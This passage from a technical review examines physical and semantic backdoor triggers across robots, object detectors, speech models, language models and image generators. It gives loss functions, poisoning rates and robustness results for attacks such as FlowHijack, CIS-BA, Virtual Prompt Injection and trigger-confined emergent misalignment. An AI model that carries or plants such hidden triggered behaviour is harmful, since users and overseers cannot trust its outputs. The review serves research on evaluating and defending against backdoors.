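| Qwen2-VL 7B, AI2-THOR | 17 → 34 | 40.2 → 59.2 | 22.5 → 0 |
| InternVL3 8B, OmniGibson | 11 → 23 | 46.5 → 74.1 | 50.0 → 0 |
| InternVL3 8B, AI2-THOR | 16 → 26 | 69.0 → 80.8 | 81.3 → 0 |

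The ASR counts only cases where the agent finished the hidden task. The agents completed few normal tasks, but models fine-tuned without a backdoor did no better. Each benchmark had 100 trigger-free test scenarios, so a measured false activation rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Zhan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not offer this kind of preference training with images. With ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4o's ASR was 32.4% and 55.8%, and its false activation rate was 10% and 19.5%.

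Recognising the trigger and carrying out the hidden task were separate skills. When the researchers skipped the first stage on Qwen2-VL in OmniGibson, the model switched behaviour almost perfectly, but it finished the hidden task in only 58% to 68% of tests and completed only 3% or 4% of normal tasks.

They also put the knife in places where it had never appeared in training, such as bathrooms, gardens and supermarkets. Across 27 tasks in five scenes, the agents started the hidden behaviour 92.3% of the time. This is an activation rate, not an attack success rate (ASR), because it doesn't require the agent to finish the behaviour.

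OmniGibson draws labelled boxes around the important objects in the picture, which makes recognition easier than it would be in a real kitchen. The AI2-THOR tests had no boxes, and in most failures there the agent did not react to the trigger at all. One cause was that the vase could be small or partly hidden.

### An upside-down cup

A trigger can also be the state of an object. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot-arm model to fail when an upside-down cup was in view, while an upright cup had little effect. The model, $\pi_0$, produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in many small steps.

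The attack changes the direction of the early steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the starting noise, $A^\star$ the faulty movement that the attacker wants, and $o^+$ the robot's input with the trigger in view. The network $v_\theta$ computes the direction of each step, and the backdoor term of the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim U[0,\,0.4]}\big\|v_\theta(A^\tau,o^+,\tau)-(A^\star-\varepsilon)\big\|^2,\qquad A^\tau=(1-\tau)\,\varepsilon+\tau A^\star.$$

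Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement), so the term covers only the first 40% of the process. The later steps carry the error forward, and the gripper misses its target. Two other terms preserve normal performance and keep the faulty movements at a normal speed.

In this work, an attack succeeds if the robot fails its task, and the attack success rate (ASR) measures how often that happens when the trigger is present. The researchers ran the main tests of the cup in simulation, on a set of tasks where the backdoored robot failed every time with the trigger present and about 2% of the time without it. The ASR stayed above 95% when the cup was half or twice its trained size, and it was at least 95% at two new positions. At 1% of the trained size, the ASR fell to 21%. The researchers tested no sizes between 1% and 50%, so the size at which the trigger stops working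 is unknown.

An and colleagues see the drop at 1% as evidence that the model learned what an upside-down cup is rather than a tiny pattern of pixels. This evidence is weak, because either kind of model would probably miss a cup that small. Their test of other orientations is more convincing. The robot failed only about 10% of the time when the same cup stood upright or lay on its side, so most of the effect depended on the cup being upside down. Those failures may include some false activations, since the robot usually fails only 2% of the time.

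The trigger was less reliable on other sets of simulated tasks, where the attack success rate was 64%, 73% and 91%. The 64% comes from long tasks, which the backdoored robot failed 17% of the time even without the trigger. If those failures would have happened anyway, the trigger made the robot fail about 57% of the remaining tasks.

State triggers can be difficult to implant. An adapted version of BadVLA, an earlier attack, reached only 11% with the cup on the tasks where FlowHijack reached 100%. BadVLA trains the part of the model that processes images to represent triggered and ordinary scenes very differently. An and colleagues suspect that this conflicts with the model's earlier training, which taught it to treat an upright and an upside-down cup as nearly the same. FlowHijack avoids this conflict by acting mainly on how the robot moves.

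The researchers also tested a real robot arm with two cameras on ten desktop and kitchen tasks. The triggers included an open drawer, a lid on a cup and a white bag in the background. They report that the arm consistently failed when the trigger was present, but they describe only two cases and give no success rates. In one, the bag made the arm drift and miss an ink bottle, and in the other, the gripper closed on air beside a bowl. The measurements of size, position and state therefore apply only to the simulator.

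### A person under an umbrella

The appearance of any object changes with light and viewpoint, but its position relative to another object may change less. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, used such a relation as the trigger for object detectors, which mark each object they find with a box. Their example is a person holding an umbrella overhead. If $p$ stands for the person's box and $u$ for the umbrella's, with vertical positions measured downwards from the top of the picture, the trigger is present when

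$$\text{top}_u<\text{top}_p<\text{bottom}_u\quad\text{and}\quad \text{left}_u<\text{left}_p<\text{right}_p<\text{right}_u.$$

The top of the person's head is then level with the umbrella, which extends past the person on both sides. These inequalities still hold if both boxes move by the same distance or are enlarged by the same factor. The definition therefore covers the shifts and size changes that stopped the BadNets patch from working, although the detector still has to learn the definition from examples.

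The attacker doesn't need new pictures. Zhao and colleagues found the relation in 1,779 (1.5%) of the 118,287 training images in MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They changed only the labels, either labeling the person as a stop sign or deleting the person from the list of objects. The attack became reliable once at least 0.9% of the images were poisoned.

The backdoor was tested on nine real videos filmed with a phone. Six varied the light from indoor to strong sun, the distance from 1 to 17 metres and the angle through a full turn. For two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, the average attack success rate on these videos was between 98.8% and 99.7%, and the lowest rate for any video was 95.7%. The other three varied how the person held the umbrella and swapped in a different person or umbrella, and the average rate was between 95% and 98%.

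These are some of the strongest results for a physical trigger under changing conditions, but they come from less than five minutes of film (17,100 frames at 60 frames per second), and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Misclassifying a person as a stop sign is better evidence of a working trigger than failing to detect the person, because a detector may miss a distant person even without the trigger.

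Failures to activate and false activations were both most common near the boundary of the relation. When the person and umbrella did not meet the conditions, the average false activation rate was between 0.5% and 3.9%, depending on the detector and the attack, but it reached 11% in one video. In that video, both kinds of error came from frames where the boxes only just met or missed one of the conditions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger umbrella would help the attacker.

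The trigger also appears in 1.5% of ordinary photographs, so people walking in the rain would regularly activate the backdoor without any help from the attacker. The false activation rate excludes these cases because the trigger is present in them.

The researchers looked inside YOLOv3 to see where the backdoor acted. The detector divides the picture into coarser and finer grids. On the 40 by 40 grid, the stop-sign score rose sharply at the person under the umbrella but not at two other people nearby. This did not happen on the 80 by 80 grid, probably because each of its cells draws on too small an area to include both the person and the umbrella.

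### Pasted, generated and printed triggers

When suitable photographs do not already exist, an attacker has to stage them or make them artificially. Wenger and colleagues tested the simplest artificial method. They photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them onto pictures of faces. They trained models on these pictures, then tested the models on photographs of people wearing the real objects. The ASR for real objects closely followed the ASR for pasted ones as the share of poisoned pictures rose from 0 to 40%.

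This comparison matters because a model trained on artificial pictures could learn to respond to traces of the editing instead of the object. Pasting may leave sharp edges or unnatural lighting, just as shrinking left black borders in the experiments by Li and colleagues. An attack that relied on such traces would look successful on other pasted pictures but fail with a real pair of sunglasses. The real photographs rule this out, but only for two fairly large objects on the same ten volunteers.

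Image generators can add objects with more natural light and shadow. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) uses generative models to choose a visible object as the trigger and insert it into each picture in a form that suits the scene. This saves the time and labour of staging photographs, and the paper reports that the backdoor also works in physical settings. Zhao and colleagues similarly used a diffusion model to generate trigger pictures under many different conditions for Detector Collapse, an attack on object detectors.

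A trigger can be much less effective once it is printed and photographed. The trigger in *BadCLIP++* looks like a QR code, which people are used to seeing on posters and packaging. The attacker optimises the pattern and places it at random positions in the training images. On a model that matches images with text, the trigger's ASR was 99.99% digitally and 65.0% in the physical test.

The ASR of earlier triggers fell far more. It dropped from 97.0% to 17.9% for a BadNets patch, from 98.3% to 16.0% for a trigger called TrojVQA, and from 98.8% to zero for BadCLIP, the predecessor of BadCLIP++. The digital ASRs of all four triggers, including BadCLIP++, were within three percentage points of each other, so they did not predict the differences in front of a camera.

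### A sound played in a room

A sound trigger mixes with whatever else the microphone picks up. In a simple model, the recording at time $m$ is

$$y(m)=(k_s*s)(m)+(k_\delta*\delta)(m-m_0)+n(m),$$

where $s$ is someone's speech, $\delta$ is the trigger, $m_0$ is the moment when the trigger starts and $n$ is background noise. The filters $k_s$ and $k_\delta$ describe how the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone alter each sound, and $*$ applies them. An attacker who edits an audio file can choose $m_0$ and avoid the filters and the noise. One who plays a sound in a room knows neither what the person will say nor exactly when the recording will start.

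Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, designed a backdoor that sounds in the physical world can trigger. An acoustic foundation model turns sound into lists of numbers, called representations, which developers use for tasks such as transcribing speech or recognising a speaker. The attacker publishes a backdoored model without knowing which task developers will use it for. The triggers were ordinary sounds: a siren, a flute, an oboe and a barking dog.

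Because the task is unknown, the attacker cannot choose a target label. The backdoor instead makes the representation useless whenever the trigger plays. If $\hat{x}$ is a recording with the trigger mixed in and $f$ gives the representation from an early layer of the model, the loss is

$$L=\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(f(\hat{x}),u)\big]+L_{\text{benign}}.$$

The vector $u$ is all ones, and $D$ measures how far the representation's direction is from that of $u$. Since $u$ contains no information about the speech, a model that produces it passes on nothing useful. The benign term keeps the representations useful for recordings without the trigger.

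Yun and colleagues mixed the trigger into randomly chosen recordings at random times, so that the model would respond to it regardless of what was being said or when the trigger began. They did not simulate room echo or different microphones, so any robustness to those had to come from the rest of the training.

Mixing in triggers digitally badly hurt performance on all nine tasks they tried. A speaker-recognition system built on the backdoored model identified 76.9% of speakers correctly without the siren and 0.7% with it. They also tested speech transcription over the air in a real room. A tablet played 204 recordings to a laptop's microphone one metre away, and in one version of the test a second loudspeaker on the opposite side played the trigger. The table gives the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the system got wrong.

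| What the system received | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, digital | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Speech, played aloud | 15.3 | 16.6 |
| Speech and trigger, digital | 13.8 | 99.9 |
| Speech and trigger, one loudspeaker | 25.1 | 80.7 |
| Speech and trigger, two loudspeakers | 24.8 | 82.7 |

A one-second sound made the system get more than 80% of the words wrong. Some of these errors came from the sound itself, which also raised the clean model's error rate to about 25%. The difference of 56 to 58 percentage points between the two models is a better measure of the backdoor's effect. The researchers made the trigger about as loud as the speech in this test, but normally 10 decibels quieter in their digital tests. This may be one reason the clean model did worse over the air.

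The test used a single room and a single distance, and Yun and colleagues adjusted the loudspeakers to keep the volume at the microphone constant. An attacker in a busy bank or a moving car would not have that control. Their digital experiments give some idea of what happens when the volume is wrong. A model trained with a trigger 10 decibels quieter than the speech had a word error rate of 98.4% when tested at that level, but 53.7% when the trigger was 20 decibels quieter than the speech. A model trained on the quieter trigger still reached 88.2% when the trigger was louder than in training. Turner and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in images, where strengthening a faint trigger did not weaken the attack.

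Everyday sounds could activate a backdoor by accident, as bandanas could. For example, a passing ambulance could activate one triggered by a siren. To avoid this, Yun and colleagues trained one model to respond only to a beep followed by a bark. The word error rate was 81.9% for that sequence, 14.9% for the bark alone, 11.9% for the beep alone and 12.5% when the bark came first. They tested the sequence only digitally, and echo in a room could blur the two sounds together.

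## Triggers defined by meaning in language and image-generation models

A text trigger can be an exact string or a feature that many different texts share, such as a topic. Qin, Hua and colleagues contrast the trigger "the prompt ends in abc123", which only one ending matches, with "the year is 2028", which a user can convey in many ways. Most of the experiments below use large language models, which read a prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and write a reply.

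### What can change in a text

A trigger's position seems to matter less in text than in images. A word usually remains the same token when it moves to another sentence, whereas moving a patch by three pixels changes the network's input at both the old and new positions. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt had little effect on backdoored language models.

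A trigger word can stay the same when the surrounding topic changes, but a misspelling can turn it into different tokens. A paraphrase may drop the word or replace it with a synonym, and a translation replaces almost everything except names and emoji. A topic stays the same through misspelling, paraphrase and translation, since a question about a politician is still about that politician in French. But the model has to recognise the topic in the new language, and poisoned examples in English may not teach it to.

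*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes two kinds of trigger, both published in 2021, that use sentence structure or style instead of inserted words. The syntactic attack, introduced in *Hidden Killer* (2021), rewrites each triggered sentence into a chosen grammatical structure. For example, every triggered film review might open with a clause beginning with "when". The style attack rewrites a sentence in a distinctive style but keeps its meaning. Swapping individual words for synonyms should leave both triggers mostly intact. A full paraphrase could remove either one, because it can change the grammar or style while keeping the meaning.

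Papers use different names for these triggers. *Lethe* (2025) classes topic and syntax triggers together as "triggerless", since neither needs a particular word. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses "semantic" for triggers that blend naturally with legitimate input. A trigger that is semantic in this sense may still fail when paraphrased.

### Partial and misspelled triggers

Language models trained to respond to one exact string often also respond to parts of it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to repeat a fixed hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. They drew between zero and five of these tokens at random, 100 times for each number, and added them to new prompts.

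The results varied by model, though Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by size or training method. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. If two of the five tokens are bars, a token chosen at random is a bar 40% of the time, which would explain most of these activations. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning.

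Microsoft contrasts backdoors that tolerate variations in the trigger with those in ordinary software, which respond only to the exact phrase. This tolerance has a drawback for the attacker. If a vertical bar can activate the backdoor, a user who pastes in a table drawn with bars may activate it by accident.

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) tested variants of the trigger "James Bond". Changing it to "Jim Bond" or "James Bind" lowered the attack success rate, but the rate remained substantial. Swapping the two names or leaving one out lowered it a lot. "Bind" resembles "Bond" in spelling but not in meaning, so tolerance of small changes does not show that a model has learned what a trigger means.

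An attacker can make the backdoor more selective. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training the model to ignore inputs that resemble the trigger but don't match it, much as cross-trigger training does for images. *Lethe* describes an attack that works only when several trigger words all appear in different parts of the prompt, which sharply reduces accidental activations.

### The duck experiment

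Training a language model on harmful data from one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested whether a trigger in the training data can limit the harmful answers to prompts that contain the trigger.

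According to Saxena, an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues had confined misalignment in this way, but 97% of its training examples were normal and 3% contained the trigger. The normal examples might have taught the model to behave differently with and without the trigger. Saxena therefore left them out, so every training example was harmful and contained the trigger.

The main experiments used 1,247 examples of bad medical advice. Each question ended with an instruction to put the reply between a start tag and an end tag. To test the trained models, Saxena asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and sampled 50 answers to each, or 400 per condition. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish,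 above 50 for coherence.

Models trained on the harmful data without a trigger gave misaligned answers 9.5% to 23.5% of the time. After training with the trigger instruction, Qwen 2.5 14B gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time when the instruction was present and 0% when it was absent. The rates were 13.0% and 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 12.2% and 1.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The models had therefore linked the harmful behaviour to the trigger without seeing any normal examples.

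In this test on Qwen, rewording the instruction weakened the effect. The original wording gave 21.8% misaligned answers, a close paraphrase 11.2% and a vaguer one 10.0%. With 400 answers per wording, the drop from 21.8% to 11.2% is about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. The difference between the two paraphrases is small enough to be chance. Both paraphrases still named the tags, so the model could have been responding to those tokens.

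Saxena trained Qwen 2.5 14B, again without normal examples, on a trigger in ordinary language: an instruction to start the response with "it looks like a duck". Saxena describes the misalignment rate without the trigger only as near zero. The table gives the percentage rates for four phrases, with 95% confidence intervals calculated for two possible sample sizes.

| Phrase in the test prompt | Misaligned answers | Interval with 80 answers | Interval with 400 answers |
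|---|---|---|---|
| "it looks like a duck" (trained) | 17.5 | 11–27 | 14–22 |
| "it quacks like a duck" | 23.8 | 16–34 | 20–28 |
| "it walks like a duck" | 17.5 | 11–27 | 14–22 |
| "it's probably a duck" | 15.0 | 9–24 | 12–19 |

The stated sample size is 400, but it appears to have been 80. After allowing for rounding, all four rates are multiples of 1.25%, as they would be with 80 answers (14, 19, 14 and 12 of them misaligned). With 400 answers, each rate would have only a one-in-five chance of being such a multiple.

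The sample size determines whether the differences between phrases mean anything. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ answers, the usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]/n}}.$$

By chance alone, $z$ is above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time. Comparing "quacks" with the trained phrase gives $z\approx1.0$ for 80 answers and 2.2 for 400. With 80 answers, even the largest difference in the table, between "quacks" and "probably", gives only 1.4, so all the differences could be due to chance. With 400, "quacks" would stand out, but only narrowly against the trained phrase. The evidence is therefore weak that the "quacks" phrase, which the model never saw in training, has a real advantage.

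The evidence for a difference between having a duck phrase and having none is much stronger. Even the lowest interval in the table starts at 9%, well above a rate near zero.

All four phrases contain the word "duck", and Saxena reports no comparison with a phrase such as "it looks like a goose", so the results don't establish Saxena's conclusion that the model learned the concept of duck-related phrases. The model may have responded to that one word, or to any instruction to begin with a set sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that backdoors trained on an exact string still responded to fragments of it. This weakens Saxena's argument that surviving a paraphrase sets the duck trigger apart from classical backdoors, which changing a single character can disable.

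The trigger confined the behaviour less well when the harmful data were about money. Models trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the trigger and 21% to 40% with it. Models trained on advice about extreme sports did so 1% to 3% of the time without the trigger and 9% to 26% with it. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are so common in general knowledge that the model cannot easily separate them from the harmful advice.

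These rates are also all multiples of 1.25%, so they may come from 80 answers each. If they do, the difference for Llama on financial advice (13.75% without the trigger and 21.25% with it) could be chance. Adding normal examples to the financial data did help in Saxena's tests, cutting the rate without the trigger from 16.25% to 2.5% for Qwen and from 6.25% to zero for Gemma.

### A topic as the trigger

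Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used a whole topic as the trigger. The backdoored model answers questions on that topic as if the user had added a hidden instruction, such as to be subtly negative. Let $\mathcal{X}_t$ be the set of prompts on the topic, $p$ the hidden instruction and $\oplus$ the joining of two texts. The model $M$ should behave like this:

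$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{a reply to } x\oplus p & \text{if } x\in\mathcal{X}_t,\\ \text{a reply to } x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Nobody can list every prompt on a topic, so the attacker supplies varied example prompts. The attacker adds $p$ to each one, has a stronger model answer it, and pairs the answer with the original prompt, without $p$. The victim's model has to learn from the answers how to behave and when.

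In the main tests, Yan and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data (520 examples) for Alpaca 7B, a small model trained to follow instructions. They then tested it on 200 new prompts per topic, limiting how much their wording could overlap with the training prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that were negative about the topic. "Told openly" means that the prompt included the hidden instruction.

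| Topic | Clean model | Clean model, told openly | Backdoored model | Stronger model, told openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 11.0 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

The backdoored model's rate of 44.5% was close to that of the stronger model that wrote its poisoned answers. The questions probably limit the rate in part, since some ask for a plain fact, such as which president Biden served under. The model therefore didn't necessarily fail to recognise the topic in the other cases.

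The clean model's rate also matters, as it did for the Ed Wood review classifier. For abortion, 10 of every 100 answers from the clean model were already negative, so the backdoor changed at least 22 of the other 90, an ASR of at least 24%.

With only 26 poisoned examples, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from zero to 26%, and with 52 it reached 40%. Poisoning more than 1% of the data did not raise the share further.

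The trigger was also fairly selective. Yan and colleagues report little effect on contrasting topics. In another test, the trigger was a request for Python code and the hidden instruction was to insert a harmless line. The model inserted it in 39.6% of answers to Python problems but 3.0% of answers to Java problems.

Like the Ed Wood trigger, a topic trigger needs no attacker at the time of use. Yan and colleagues describe their method as strictly a "targeted poisoning attack" and a backdoor only in a loose sense, because the trigger is the subject of the prompt and not something added to it. Users cannot easily avoid the effect by rewording their questions. Adding a request to avoid bias made almost no difference to the sentiment of Alpaca's answers. Removing low-quality examples before training worked much better, because the hidden instruction had made many poisoned answers fit their questions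 poorly.

A trigger defined by meaning may also be hard to recover from a finished model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, and only 1 of 512 freely generated texts related to it.

### Topics compared with trigger words

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared topic triggers with specific trigger words on the same three topics. The attacker controls the training of Llama 2 7B and can poison any share of the data. For the trigger-word attacks, the researchers added words such as "truck" or "honestly" to prompts about the topics. GPT-5-nano rated how negative each answer was, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13.

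The table gives average scores over the three topics for the simpler form of each attack. The middle column covers training sets that were 5%, 33% or 50% poisoned, and the last column covers sets that were fully poisoned.

| Attack | Trigger | Up to 50% poisoned | 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (CBA) | Several words together | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 |
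| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally more effective at producing negative bias. However, the attacks they compared differed in their training answers as well as their triggers. Virtual Prompt Injection, the most effective attack on average, used training answers written by GPT-4, while the other attacks used answers from Llama 2 itself. The researchers suggest that the GPT-4 answers explain its advantage.

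Ordinary fine-tuning on a topic is a fairer comparison with the word triggers, and it did no better. Its average score across all poisoning levels was 0.21, the same as the composite attack's and slightly below EmbedX's. It barely exceeded the clean model's score until all the training data were poisoned. At that point the model has no normal examples to learn from, so a high score could come from the model becoming more negative about everything rather than from responding to the topic. Preference training, which teaches the model to prefer the biased answer to its normal one, did produce a clear effect with a topic trigger and Llama's own answers.

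None of the attacks made answers much more positive. The best score was 0.10, slightly below the clean model's 0.13, which was already low enough to leave little room for improvement. Yan and colleagues had the same problem with Biden, because 82.5% of the clean model's answers about him were already positive.

### Many wordings of one scene

An image generator can have a backdoor triggered by a described scene, however the user words it. One such scene in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. When a prompt describes it, the model instead draws something the attacker has chosen.

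In diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors $c$. The image network uses the prompt through its cross-attention layers, which multiply $c$ by two matrices to get "keys" and "values" that guide image generation. Different wordings of the same scene tend to give similar vectors.

The attack changes only these matrices. Let $W^0$ be one of the original matrices and $W$ its edited version. In outline, the attacker minimises

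$$L(W)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|Wc_i-W^0c^\star\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big\|Wr_j-W^0r_j\big\|^2.$$

The vectors $c_1,\dots,c_m$ come from $m$ wordings of the trigger scene, and $c^\star$ comes from a description of the picture the attacker wants. The first term makes every wording have the same effect on the rest of the network as that description. The vectors $r_j$ come from fragments of the trigger prompts that leave out part of the scene, and the second term keeps the model's response to them unchanged.

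The first term helps the trigger keep working when its wording changes, much as random transformations help a patch trigger keep working when its position changes. Chen and colleagues used 11 wordings, with variations such as passive instead of active voice or "kitty" instead of "cat". With only a few wordings, the attack success rate was low or unstable.

They then had GPT-5 write 100 new wordings, and the ASR on these was 100% for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. With 100 prompts, the true failure rate could still be up to about 3%. Across five pairs of scene and target, the ASR was at least 98.9%. One of the successful prompts used emoji in place of the animals' names, so the trigger did not depend on those words.

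New wordings work because small differences between the vectors stay small after the multiplication:

$$\|Wc-Wc'\|\le\|W\|\,\|c-c'\|.$$

However, the inequality applies equally to a prompt that describes a different scene but has similar vectors. The table shows the percentage of incomplete or related prompts that activated the backdoor, out of 100 prompts of each type.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
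|---|---|---|
| No subject | 7.0 | 37.8 |
| No action | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| No object | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| No setting | 17.8 | 30.0 |
| Two elements missing | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Three elements missing | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A closely related scene | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| An unrelated scene | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On SDXL, more than a third of the prompts without a subject activated the backdoor. Their vectors were close to those of the trigger prompts, with an average similarity of 0.91 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.94 for the complete prompts. This similarity only partly explains the activations, since prompts without an action scored 0.93 but activated the backdoor much less often.

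Without the second term of the loss, incomplete prompts activated the backdoor 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on SDXL. With $\lambda=0.5$, the rates fell to 3% and 6%. These averages seem to come from fragments like those used in training, which may be why several figures in the table are higher. Increasing $\lambda$ further makes the trigger less reliable. At $\lambda=0.9$, the ASR on SDXL was only 73%.

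### An emoji that the paraphraser copies

A trigger can also survive paraphrasing because the paraphraser leaves it in the text. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a blank answer and fill in the words over several rounds. In normal training, the model learns to restore words replaced with blanks. In poisoned examples, the attacker also replaces words of the target text with the trigger, so the model learns to turn the trigger into that text.

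With an emoji as the trigger, the attack success rate on LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, was 100%. Cao and colleagues had another language model paraphrase the prompts, as a defender might. The attack success rate fell only to 94.9%, while the share of normal questions answered well fell from 82.8% to 66.4%. They conclude that the attack is robust to paraphrasing, but the paraphrased prompt they show still contains the emoji.

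Their figures indicate how often this happened. Let $s$ be the share of prompts in which the emoji survives, $a_1$ the success rate when it is there and $a_0$ the rate when it is gone. Then

$$\text{ASR after paraphrasing}=s\,a_1+(1-s)\,a_0.$$

The attacker's text never appeared in tests without a trigger, so $a_0$ should be close to zero. Since $a_1$ cannot exceed 1, $s$, the share of prompts in which the paraphraser kept the emoji, must be at least about 0.949. The test mainly measured how faithfully the paraphraser copied emoji, and a defender who deleted the emoji before paraphrasing would probably get a very different result.

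The same reasoning applies to another defence they tried, which deletes a random share $d$ of the tokens in a prompt. A one-token trigger survives with probability $1-d$, so it survives 90% of the time when a tenth of the tokens are deleted. The measured ASR mostly stayed above 90% when $d$ was below 10%. Deleting a tenth or more left even a clean model answering fewer than 70% of questions well.

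## How robustness and false activations are measured

An attack success rate (ASR) can be high for reasons that have little to do with the trigger's robustness. In the emoji test, for example, the paraphraser mostly copied the trigger. A careful test needs controls that rule out such explanations and a measure of how often the backdoor activates when it should not.

### Controls and what they rule out

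The tester should train the model once and test that same model under every condition. Wenger and colleagues retrained the model for each position of the trigger earrings, so that experiment does not show whether a backdoor trained with the earrings in one position still works when they are moved.

Varying one condition at a time helps identify the cause of a failure. In one of the umbrella videos by Zhao and colleagues, the viewing angle went through a full turn while the light and distance stayed the same. YOLOv8 mistook the person for a stop sign in 95.7% of frames, compared with at least 99.5% in the other five videos of that group, so the angle probably caused the drop. Testers also have to combine conditions, because these can interact. For example, a trigger might work in poor light or at a distance but fail when both conditions are present.

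Some test conditions should be ones the attacker did not train on. *GhostSplat* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) attacks networks that build a 3D scene from a few photographs. Its trigger is a faint pattern of smooth stripes added to each photograph, which makes the network insert an object of the attacker's choice into the scene. On 200 new scenes the ASR was 96%, and it was 98% after JPEG compression at quality 30 or after halving and restoring the resolution. However, the training images had included JPEG qualities from 25 to 89 and the same resolution change, so only the scenes were new. A fainter version of the trigger was less effective at JPEG quality 10, which is below the training range.

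The tester should also run the same inputs without the trigger, in case the model gives the attacker's result anyway. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that read images and text, includes backdoors meant to make a model follow harmful instructions. A small image patch used as the trigger had little effect on one model, which followed 32.3% of the instructions with the patch and 26.1% without it. Before poisoning, the model had followed 35.6%.

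Running triggered inputs on a clean model, as Gu and colleagues did with the yellow square, shows whether the trigger affects the output even without a backdoor. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) attacked world models, learned simulators that predict how a scene will change after an action. A controller uses these predictions to choose actions. In a simulated walking task, a patch in the camera image cut the score from 961 to 42 when the controller used a backdoored world model. With a clean world model, the score was 940 with or without the patch.

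Clean models can also have weaknesses that look like backdoors. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call these "natural trojans". They can arise when a model learns a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. A trigger that only exploits such a shortcut should also work on a clean model trained on the same kind of data.

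### Success, false activation and wrong triggers

For a condition $c$, a trigger function $T$ and a target label $t$, the tester can estimate three rates:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_c &= \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_w(c(T(x)))=t\}\big] &&\text{(success rate)}\\
F_c &= \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_w(c(x))=t\}\big] &&\text{(false activation rate)}\\
W_c &= \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_w(c(T'(x)))=t\}\big] &&\text{(wrong-trigger rate)}
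\end{aligned}$$

Here $T'$ adds a trigger other than the one the attacker chose, and $x$ ranges over inputs that a clean model would not label $t$. The earlier robustness score $R(\mathcal{D})$ is the weighted average success rate $\sum_c w_cR_c$, where the weights $w_c$ sum to 1. The worst-case success rate is $\min_c R_c$.

Papers differ in which inputs, if any, they exclude from the ASR. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) excludes only inputs that belong to the target class. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only inputs that the backdoored model gets right without the trigger. Suppose a model is tested on 100 blurred pictures, none from the target class. Without the trigger, it labels 50 correctly, gives 20 the target label and gives 30 other wrong labels. With the trigger, it gives the target label to 30 of the pictures it had labeled correctly, all 20 that already had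 the target label and 25 of those with other wrong labels. The ASR is 75% under the first paper's rule, which counts all 100 pictures, and 60% under the second's, which counts only the 50 labeled correctly without the trigger.

Gao and colleagues used the same success test for the real trigger, wrong triggers and clean inputs. A scene passes if the attacker's object shows up strongly enough in the result. The table gives the percentage of 200 scenes that passed.

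| Model | Pattern added to the photographs | Scenes with the object |
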